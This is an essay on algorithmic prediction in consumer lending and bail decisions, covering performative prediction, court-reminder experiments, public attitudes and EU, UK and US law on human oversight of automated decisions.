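The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas (2020) points out in *Predicting the Future* that institutions often rely on algorithms least when mistakes are most serious, although we might expect the opposite if algorithms predict better than people. Banks use algorithms for credit cards and small consumer loans, but a committee discusses a loan of many millions to a large company. Many universities admit undergraduates by a formula based on grades, but few would hire a professor that way. Police forces use algorithms to predict burglaries, but not embezzlement or serious police misconduct.

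Rona-Tas accepts that algorithms usually predict better than people. He cites a review of 136 studies in which trained experts beat the statistical model in only 6%. He thinks people can still have good reasons to prefer human judgment, and that most of those reasons concern the social relations around a decision, including who bears the consequences when it goes wrong.

### Who pays for a mistake

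He argues that a consumer lender can make do with a cheap, rough guess about each applicant because other people bear much of the cost of its mistakes. Customers who repay cover the losses from those who don't, or investors absorb the losses if the lender has sold them the loans. A bank that lends $100 million to one company can't pass on a loss so easily. The company also has some power over the bank, since it can offer to buy other services and its failure would hurt them both.

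Decisions depend on surrounding relations, institutions and expectations, which is usually called social embeddedness. Rona-Tas argues that prediction contests leave out "the social and power relations surrounding individual decisions". A contest has one clearly defined outcome, and neither the forecaster nor the person concerned can change it. A real lender has several aims. A customer who always pays late may be very profitable because of the penalties, and a lender that wants to grow has to accept some bad borrowers. The lender can set its algorithm aside when such aims matter more than avoiding default, but the borrower cannot.

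This only partly explains consumer lending. Large corporate loans are also rarer and more varied than consumer loans, so a model has fewer useful cases to learn from. If a reviewer can prevent even a small share of the losses on a $100 million loan, a committee is worth its cost regardless of the borrower's power. A bank's use of committees is therefore weak evidence that relations explain the difference, and no evidence that committees predict better. Consumer lenders also have more to gain from accuracy than Rona-Tas suggests. In the car-loan experiment by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, the algorithm's loans were more profitable than the underwriters'.

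Bail fits his account less well. US judges have kept the final decision, even though his account implies that bail should be one of the first decisions that courts automate fully. A defendant suffers most of the harm from a needless detention and has almost no bargaining power. His contrast between street crime and white-collar crime comes from policing and doesn't fully apply to bail either, since staff in the Dane County trial scored every new case whatever the charge.

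His argument is stronger on another point. Courts and lenders predict in order to act, and their actions can change what happens next.

### When a decision changes the outcome it predicts

Suppose a woman who has never borrowed money applies for a loan. Using the little information available, a model estimates her risk of default at 12%. The lender's cut-off is 10%, so it refuses her. If she applies again a year later, her credit file is still empty and the estimate is the same. If she had received a small loan and repaid it, the same model might have estimated her risk at 6%.

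In this case the refusal stopped her from showing that she was a good borrower, but it needn't have made her a worse one. A high interest rate, by contrast, can raise the risk itself by making the loan harder to repay.

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced a mathematical framework for such effects, called performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. The main idea fits in one formula:

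PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ is the model, and D(θ) is the data that result once the lender uses it. Risk is the model's average error on a set of data, and PR, the performative risk, is its average error on D(θ). Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, but θ appears twice in this formula because a new model changes both the predictions and the behaviour being predicted.

To apply this to the woman with no credit history, take 100 applicants like her and suppose that the lender now approves them all but charges more for higher predicted risk. One model predicts a 20% risk for each of them, so the lender charges 24% interest, and at that price 20 of them default. Another model predicts 10%, the lender charges 12%, and 10 default. These numbers are invented. The table gives each model's average squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0:

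| | Error on data from loans at 24% | Error on data from loans at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts 20% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Model that predicts 10% | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Each model does better than the other on the data that its own use produces. A lender that charges 24% and tests the second model on its existing records will find it slightly worse and keep the first. The lender would have to offer loans at 12% to discover that half the defaults were avoidable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model "performatively stable" when the data its use produces give no reason to replace it, and they compare such models to echo chambers.

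A model can reduce error by learning, which means fitting current data better, or by steering, which means changing people's behaviour so that the new data are easier to predict. Switching to the second model raises the error on current data by 0.01, but steering then reduces the error by 0.08.

Steering helps the borrowers in this example, but it can also harm them. A third lender could predict that all 100 borrowers will default, then ruin them by charging interest that none of them could pay. Its predictions would all be correct, so its performative risk would be zero, the best possible result.

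Rona-Tas concludes that we can predict the future only to the extent that we can't change it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made a similar argument about economic forecasts in 1928. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the outcome. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

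This weakens Rona-Tas's claim about prediction but supports his worry about its use. A lender can have an accurate model and still cause some of the defaults the model predicts. Checking the predictions against the outcomes would not reveal this, because they would match.

The example shows how a borrower could get stuck, but not how often this happens. She can escape if another lender uses a different model, or if her own lender approves a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Her position is worse if a low score also affects her outside lending. Rona-Tas notes that US employers, landlords and car insurers also use credit data, so a bad score can keep someone out of a job or raise their bills, making another missed payment more likely. Some scoring companies have also bought payroll records. If they add these to the score, it can fall just after someone loses a job, when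 they may most need a loan.

Detention can have a similar effect on a defendant. Someone who loses their job while in jail may be more likely to get into trouble afterwards. A man who pleads guilty to get home sooner gets a conviction, which adds points to his PSA score. He may therefore look riskier at his next bail hearing than he would have if the first judge had released him.

If the defendant lost his job and his flat because he was jailed, his risk may have risen, in which case the higher score correctly reflects harm that the court helped to cause. If only his record changed, the score overstates his risk. Either way, the second judge can't tell from the score how much of it comes from the first judge's decision.

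### When a text message lowers the risk

A court can also deliberately make a prediction that a defendant will miss court wrong, by helping the defendant to appear. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, tested two cheap ways of doing this in New York City, among people with a summons for a minor offence such as disorderly conduct or drinking in public. These people typically don't face detention or bail, but a judge issues an arrest warrant if they miss court. About 40% of them, roughly 100,000 people, missed court in 2015.

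The summons form may have been part of the reason people missed court. It gave plenty of space to details such as the person's height and hair colour, and put the court date near the bottom, below the police officer's details. Only the back mentioned a warrant. The researchers helped the city redesign the form, with the date and place of the hearing at the top and a bold warning about the warrant on the front.

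Police officers began using the new form at different times between March and August 2016, often when their old pad ran out, so researchers could compare people who got an officer's last old forms with people who got the same officer's first new ones. Missed court dates fell from 47% with the old form to 40.8% with the new one. The city didn't assign the forms at random, but the two groups had similar records and offences, so the new form is the likely cause of the drop.

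The second study was a randomised experiment with 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the police a mobile number. Some got no messages, while others got one a week before the hearing, another three days before and a third the day before:

| Messages | Fall in missed court dates, from 37.9% without messages |
|---|---|
| Reminder and a prompt to plan the journey and set an alarm | 6.0 points |
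| Reminder and a warning about the warrant | 8.9 points |
| A mix of both | 9.9 points |
| Average for all messages | 8.0 points |

Fishbane and colleagues conclude that many people miss court because they forget the date or never properly take it in. In a separate online experiment, they asked New Yorkers to imagine getting a summons, showed them either the old form or the new one, and tested their memory shortly afterwards. Among those who saw the old form, 19% recalled the court date, compared with 38% of those who saw the new one.

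The text message result is limited because only about 11% of the people with a summons gave a number, and they were already somewhat more likely to appear than the others. They also faced minor charges. *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial that is closer to bail. The trial randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to get text reminders or not. The reminders cut the share with a warrant for missing court from 12.1% to 9.7%, and the share jailed for missing court from 6.2% to 4.8%.

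Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe earlier evidence on court-date reminders as mixed. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials of policies on poverty, reports that text reminders had no effect on missed court dates among homeless defendants. Only 35% of those who should have received a message got one, and those who did were not significantly more likely to appear. A phone number may be out of date, or the person may face an obstacle that a text can't fix.

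These results mean that a defendant's risk score depends partly on whether the court sends reminders. Suppose a defendant has a 38% risk of missing court without a reminder and a 30% risk with one, roughly the averages in the New York experiment. If a court considers a needless detention half as bad as a missed hearing, its cut-off for detention is 33%. It would therefore detain this defendant if it sent no reminder but release him if it sent one, even though his record is the same.

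A defendant's risk of missing court depends partly on what the court does, such as whether it sends him a reminder. A judge who can order a reminder needs to know the risk with one. A model trained on cases from before the county sent reminders will instead estimate the risk without one, which is too high. Retraining the model on newer cases would help, as long as the county kept sending reminders. If the county later cut the service, the model's estimate would be too low.

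An average effect is also a poor guide to what would help a particular person. One defendant may have a 38% risk of missing court because he forgets appointments, and another because he has no way to get there or is thinking of leaving the state. The PSA counts missed hearings but doesn't record the reasons for them. A judge or pretrial officer could ask about the reasons, then offer a reminder, a lift or a later hearing. Even if they predict no better than the score, they can help by finding out what would make the defendant more likely to appear.

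When Fishbane and colleagues asked members of the public how to reduce missed court hearings, only 43% preferred reminders or clearer forms to tougher penalties. For other failures, such as an unpaid bill or a missed doctor's appointment, an average of 65% did. The public also thought that missing court was more deliberate than these other failures. In another experiment, 89% of judges, lawyers and other professionals preferred reminders or clearer forms, although the sample was small and people who favour reform may have been more likely to take part.

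An institution can adopt a prediction and drop the help that was meant to prevent the harm. In a case Rona-Tas describes, Chicago police listed more than 400 people at the highest predicted risk of involvement in gun violence. The original plan was to warn them, arrest them for minor violations and offer them help, but the help never came. Gun violence rose slightly after the police introduced the list, though that doesn't prove that the list caused the rise.

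### Promises and long relationships

In relationship lending, a bank deals with the same borrower for years and both expect to continue. For example, a hotel owner who has used her local bank for 15 years might miss two payments after a wet summer. If the manager gives her until spring, she may then pay this bank before her other creditors, partly out of gratitude and partly because she will need it again.

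A model that included the 15 years as a variable might show that long-standing customers default less. But the low default rate would depend on managers making allowances and on customers remembering them. If the bank replaced its managers with a rule that demanded full repayment after two missed payments, customers would lose one of their reasons for loyalty. The model could then underestimate defaults, because its data came from years when managers had discretion.

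Loyalty to a particular bank is harder to transfer than soft information, such as a supplier's private knowledge of a customer. An outsider who learned that information could use it, but a rival bank that bought the hotel owner's whole file would still be a stranger to her. Rona-Tas finds this kind of mutual dependence mainly in corporate lending. The owner of a small hotel has much less power over her bank, but the bank still has something to lose if she leaves.

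A mother who tells a judge that she will bring her son to court is giving evidence about him, but her public promise also makes him more likely to appear. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) doesn't count family support. A court could add a box for it, but lawyers would soon learn to get the box ticked, and the court couldn't tell from a tick whether the mother means what she says or has a car to bring him.

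If there is time, a judge can ask a defendant's relative whether she will make sure he appears in court. In the city with 62 bail judges, most decisions came before the hearing, so a relative would have had little chance to change them. An argument for human judgment that depends on what people say in court is weak if the court doesn't listen to them. The court could also find out how reliable relatives' promises are by recording them and checking which defendants appeared.

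Supporters of automation can reply that ties like these are often unfair. A newcomer who opens a hotel across the road may have equally good accounts but no 15-year history with the bank. A defendant whose mother can't leave work may have nobody to speak for him. If bank managers mostly know people of their own class or ethnic group, relationship lending will favour that group even if no manager dislikes other groups. Some officials are also prejudiced, and Rona-Tas himself accepts that a score could be preferable to "biased loan officers or prejudiced judges".

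Relationships can also corrupt decisions about powerful borrowers. Rona-Tas notes that large companies pay the agencies that rate their debt, which gives the agencies a clear conflict of interest. At the Chinese lender, family support was associated with better results and a shared hometown with worse ones, so relationships can help or harm a decision.

Rona-Tas answers that models reproduce prejudice too. Past discrimination affects who has savings, a good credit record or a clean criminal record, and a model's predictions can carry those patterns forward. That is a good reason not to assume a score is neutral, but a bank can still test a model for bias more easily than it can test a manager.

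A lender can separate a useful tie from favouritism by asking whether it would count for a stranger. A son's written agreement to help with the payments would count for any borrower, but a manager's feeling that people from his own town are reliable would help only those people. A fifteen-year repayment record would also count for anyone, but a newcomer has had no chance to build one. A bank that values long relationships could reduce this unfairness by offering newcomers small first loans, which would also help the woman with the empty credit file.

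### What people accept, and whether it is fair

Even if a model predicts well, the people it affects may not accept its decisions. In *Humans versus machines* (2022), Kern, Gerdon and colleagues asked 3,930 people in Germany to rate short descriptions of decisions by banks, employers, employment agencies and prisons. In some versions a program made the decision. In the others a person decided, using either a program's recommendation or only information from it. None of the versions described a decision made without computers.

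On average, people rated an automated recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than full automation. They were especially opposed to full automation in decisions about early release from prison, and less troubled by it in banking. In banking, they rated a recommendation followed by a human decision somewhat fairer than a mainly human one. They also thought it less fair to use information about a person from the internet.

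The prison question was about early release, so it is only indirect evidence about bail. Kern and colleagues also did not tell people how accurate each method was, so someone who preferred a human decision-maker may have valued human involvement for its own sake or may have guessed that a person would make fewer mistakes.

The law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch surveyed about 4,000 people for Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*. Each person considered one of four situations: a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a medical trial or a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decisionmaker, gave some information about both and then allowed the person to switch.

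Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm. For the bank loan, 58.4% chose it, but for the traffic fine, 56% chose a human. Without information about accuracy, 65% chose the human. When both were equally accurate, people split almost evenly, and when one was clearly more accurate, 74% chose that one. People were also more likely to choose the algorithm when it was cheaper or faster.

Much of the preference for humans therefore seems to come from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy, at least for everyday decisions. Bail, which the Brookings survey didn't cover, may be different because much more is at stake and a defendant can't shop around. People in the survey also tended to stay with whichever option they were assigned. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% kept it, as did 58% of those who started with a human. A bank could therefore influence what its customers seem to prefer by choosing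 the default.

In the Dutch survey reported in *Who is the fairest of them all?*, however, most of the 958 respondents assumed that automated systems were fairer than people. *For Me or Against Me?*, which reports six experiments on decisions in organisations, found that people considered an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from AI than from a human. They saw AI as unemotional, and the difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. A refused borrower might therefore accept the decision more readily from an automated system, but this effect could weaken if the borrower had read about biased lending models.

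None of these surveys measures whether the decisions were fair. A bank could have an employee approve every recommendation without reading it, and customers might think the process was fairer even though every result was the same. A court could use a score that reduced needless detention for every racial group and still meet strong public opposition.

Giving reasons can also make a decision seem fairer than it is. In experiments with 4,250 people, Henning and Langenbach (2024) found that people tended to see automated public decisions as less fair than human ones, but giving reasons specific to the person largely removed the difference. If a specific reason tells a refused borrower which debt counted against her, she can correct an error or pay off the debt. If the bank writes a plausible reason afterwards and the model relied on something else, she may feel fairly treated and spend a year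 paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision.

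## What the law requires of the person in the process

Many laws on automated decisions apply only when no person takes part, which gives banks and public bodies a reason to include one. A bank could have an employee sign every refusal that its software recommends, then argue that a person made the decision. Judges and legislators in Europe and the United States have tried several ways to address this problem.

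### When producing a score counts as deciding

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant explain her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

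A German case tested whether Article 22 also covers a company that only supplies the score. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after a negative report from Schufa. OQ asked Schufa how it had calculated the score, but Schufa gave only a general outline because it regarded the details as a trade secret. Schufa also argued that it made no decisions and only passed information to lenders.

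The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for debate on constitutional law, this conclusion depended on the German court's report that a poor Schufa score led lenders to refuse applicants "in almost all cases".

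The judges also wanted to close a gap in the law. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their concern that companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's final step counted as the decision. The bank could put an employee in charge of that step, and the applicant would lose the right to information about automated decisions. Schufa, which knew how the score worked, would not have to explain it, and the bank might not be able to.

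Suppose that 1,000 applicants at each of two banks have poor Schufa scores. One bank refuses 990 of them. At the other, analysts study each file and refuse 600. The first bank's practice falls under the ruling, even if an employee signs each letter, while the second bank seems to use the score as advice. The judges did not set a percentage at which advice becomes a decision, so a bank between the two can't be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

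The German traffic light is a simpler case. When the light is red, the bank refuses the customer immediately, so the bank itself has made an automated decision, regardless of how much its system relied on Schufa.

*Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the London law firm Bristows, explains that the judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, but a company needs one of the exceptions to the prohibition. According to the law firm Michalsons, the judges sent OQ's case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

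### What a refused applicant can find out

In February 2025 the same European court ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data.

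Giving an applicant a mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either to understand the result. The judges suggested that a company might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed with one missed payment on her file instead of three. If she had in fact missed only one, she would know to challenge the file. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

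The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for ordinary consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, it requires national law to let a consumer ask for human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. The consumer can get an explanation, give her view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision.

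### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the British alternative

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One change, to the exception for contracts, would let a lender treat automation as "necessary" even if an employee could have made the same decision. At present, an applicant can argue that automation isn't necessary at a bank with plenty of loan officers.

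EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first draft from the member states' governments had dropped the change. But the clarification about contracts reappeared in the preamble of the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks could begin only after the European Parliament adopted its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Article 22 therefore still applied in its original form in December 2026.

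The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Lenders can now generally make significant decisions by computer alone, though the limits are tighter when a decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

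British law is clearer than the GDPR about employees who approve automated decisions without reviewing them. A decision counts as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what that phrase covers. A British bank has more freedom to leave people out of its initial decisions than it would under the GDPR, but it can't avoid the safeguards by having someone approve each result unread.

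### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the tool as well as the decision. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Systems that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, are also high-risk. So are some tools that police forces use to assess the risk of reoffending. A European court that wanted to use a bail tool would probably have to follow the high-risk rules. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned the use of profiling or personality traits alone to predict that someone will commit a crime.

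Some simple tools may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which could include many of the if-then checks that HIIG found in German banks. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply if such a check refused someone without human involvement, because that article covers any automated processing of personal data.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

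- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Another article requires the bank or public body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Together these duties require much more than having a person sign off on decisions. But they mostly concern what the overseer is able to do, and Article 14 does not itself require a test of whether overseers catch mistakes. Even if a developer provides an override button and a clear warning about automation bias, overseers might still override the wrong cases.

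These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, justice and the other uses on the same list, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

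US federal law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons but no general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, requires the lender to state the main reasons it relied on. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

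The same duty applies whether a loan officer or a model refused the loan. Suppose a lender turns down a woman because her credit file includes a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. The notice should tell her that the debt counted against her, and she can then dispute the entry with the credit bureau. In the EU she could also ask for a person at the lender to review her case. The American route depends on an accurate notice, which is harder to ensure when a model combines thousands of variables.

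The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for these rules, issued circulars on such models in 2022 and 2023. Under the circulars, a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, and can't choose a vague reason from a standard form when the real one is different. In May 2025, under new leadership, the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Guidance only interprets the law, so the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific reasons, whatever standing the circulars now have.

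In November 2025 the Bureau also proposed removing liability under Regulation B for practices that harm a protected group without any intention to discriminate. The proposal did not remove the duty to give reasons, but it matters for scoring models, which can disadvantage a group even when nobody intends them to.

### Scores in American courts

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is about sentencing, not bail. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a drive-by shooting. The risk-scoring tool COMPAS rated him high-risk, and he was sentenced to six years in prison. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its developer kept the method secret, and that his sentence should depend on him as an individual rather than on group statistics.

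In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges could use COMPAS scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Any report containing a score must also warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses, including concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

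Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds a contradiction in this reasoning. The Wisconsin court praised risk tools for improving decisions, but accepted this use of COMPAS partly because the trial judge would have passed the same sentence without it. A tool can improve decisions only if it changes some of them. The ruling does let a judge use the score to consider whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but that question is hard to separate from whether to send the offender to prison.

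Illinois's Pretrial Fairness Act, which ended cash bail in the state in September 2023, provides that a risk tool may not be the sole basis for denying someone release. On its own, this rule is easy to satisfy, because a judge could rely almost entirely on a high score and still comply by also mentioning the charge.

Other parts of the Illinois law protect defendants better than the ban on relying solely on a score. If a judge uses a tool, the defence lawyer must receive the information and scoring system behind the result, and can challenge the tool's validity. Prosecutors have to prove the case for detention by clear and convincing evidence, and the judge has to explain a detention order in writing. The defendant can appeal. These requirements give other people something to check, whereas enforcing the ban depends on knowing how much weight the judge privately gave the score.

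States can also use a duty to explain to push judges towards the score. In New Jersey, judges must explain why if they depart from a risk assessment's recommendation when setting release conditions. This can discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier, as in Kentucky. A state that wanted judges to think about every recommendation could ask them for a short reason whether they follow it or not.

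### Whether people can do what these laws ask

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposed laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches:

| Approach | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | *State v. Loomis* |
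| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

He objects to restricting "solely" automated decisions because an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a superficial human step. In areas such as criminal justice, a person usually makes the final decision anyway, so the rule changes nothing. A right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on the person the decision harmed, who may not know about the right or have the means to use it.

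Laws that emphasise discretion rely on people to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green cites evidence that they usually can't. In one study, London police using live facial recognition judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. He also cites studies in which judges overrode recommendations for release and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

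Green argues that requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve the problem, because none of the policies defines the word. The policies suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. But people often disagree with it in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase their trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Overseeing an algorithm may also be harder than making the original decision, because an agency that adopts an algorithm for predicting better than its staff then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

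Green thinks these policies do harm because they make poor tools seem safe to use. All ten documents he found on contested American risk tools stress that people retain discretion. Agencies and sellers can take credit when a tool works and blame the employee when it doesn't. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green replies that the chief and the companies that supplied the system had chosen to use an unreliable technology in a mostly Black city, even though it was known to recognise Black faces poorly.

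The evidence since 2022 supports much of this argument, but not its strongest version. Most of the 62 bail judges made worse choices than the tool, though a small group made better ones. In Allegheny County, which Green mentions as an exception, staff caught many wrong scores because they could see the underlying records. Some people can oversee a tool when they have good information, but a legislature can't assume that the average judge or official will do so merely because a statute gives them the final say.

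### Review before an agency adopts the tool

Green wants governments to move the main check from the individual case to the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the tool is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is:

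| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only people, using the tool where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy tool** | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people, using the tool where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the tool, the agency would have to test them together before using it. It could start with laboratory experiments with members of the public, then study the officials who would do the job. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how officials used it, including whether their overrides increased racial disparities.

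The agency would then publish its case, but would need approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do for many regulations.

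Green's proposal would require a county to show that judges made better decisions with a bail score before adopting it, even if judges remained free to ignore the score. The interim results from Dane County would not meet that standard because they show no significant improvement. The proposal covers governments, not private banks, but a lender could test its analysts in the same way at much lower cost.

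Green's proposal has weaknesses. Laboratory tests may be a poor guide to decisions in a busy court, and a small county may have too few cases for a useful trial. Green also makes human decision-making the default when the evidence is unclear, so an agency must prove that a tool helps but not that its officials decide well without one. If a court's judges jail low-risk people and release high-risk ones, keeping the current practice also causes harm. A fairer test would compare the proposed arrangement with the court's current results, including needless detentions where researchers can estimate them.

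Council approval won't guarantee a good choice either, since voters may demand a harsh cut-off after a notorious crime. But it makes the people who choose the tool and the cut-off answer publicly for their choices, which addresses Green's complaint about blame better than any instruction to a judge could.

### A person who has to answer for the decision

Someone could accept all of Green's evidence and still want a named person to decide, because others can examine that person's reasons even if the person's predictions are no better than the score's. If a judge writes that a defendant must stay in jail because he threatened a witness, the defence can dispute the threat and an appeal court can consider whether it justifies detention.

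This argument is strong for bail. A detention order uses the state's power against someone no court has convicted, and Illinois requires written reasons that make an appeal useful. The state also lets the defendant speak to a person while what he says can still affect the result.

The case for having a person make the first decision is weaker in routine lending, because a lender can give reasons and offer review without it. An American lender has to explain an automated refusal just as it would explain a loan officer's, and a European applicant can ask for human review afterwards under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could therefore let software decide quickly and have trained staff handle challenges. This works only if applicants know they can object and get an answer soon enough to be useful.

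The named decision-maker should also be the right person to answer for the mistake. A judge can answer for ignoring evidence about a witness, but not for a software fault she had no way of detecting. If she takes the blame for both, the county has less reason to repair the tool. The court's records should therefore name the officials who approved the tool and set its cut-off, as well as the judge who used it.

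### What a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs the authority to change the result. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The analysts who handle yellow cases at the German banks would meet that requirement, but the front-desk staff would not. Even an analyst with this authority has little reason to use it if defaults reduce her pay but needless refusals don't.

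The reviewer also needs time. An analyst who has to clear 80 files in an eight-hour day gets six minutes for each, which isn't enough time to phone an employer or sort out whose debt is on the credit report. A judge who spends five minutes on a bail hearing has the same problem. If an institution can't give every case more time, it can review fewer cases properly.

The reviewer needs more than the score and an explanation of it, and should see the original records, know what the tool leaves out and be able to question the person concerned. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they made a preliminary decision before seeing its recommendation. A bank could try this by hiding the score until the analyst has recorded her own view. She might still change her mind for a bad reason, but the bank would have a record of her original view.

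The institution should record the fact behind each override and what happened afterwards. It should also record outcomes when the reviewer agrees with the tool, or it will never learn which warnings she missed. Some European guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. That is a useful warning, but a required rate of disagreement would be a poor target, because a reviewer with an excellent tool should seldom disagree with it, and one with a bad tool could reach any target by overriding at random.

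A bank can test its reviewers more directly by adding files with known errors to their work. If they find only two of 20 such errors, their review is mostly a formality, even if they have full authority to overrule the score. A court could alter some of the scores in closed cases and see whether judges notice during training, since it can't put invented defendants before a judge.
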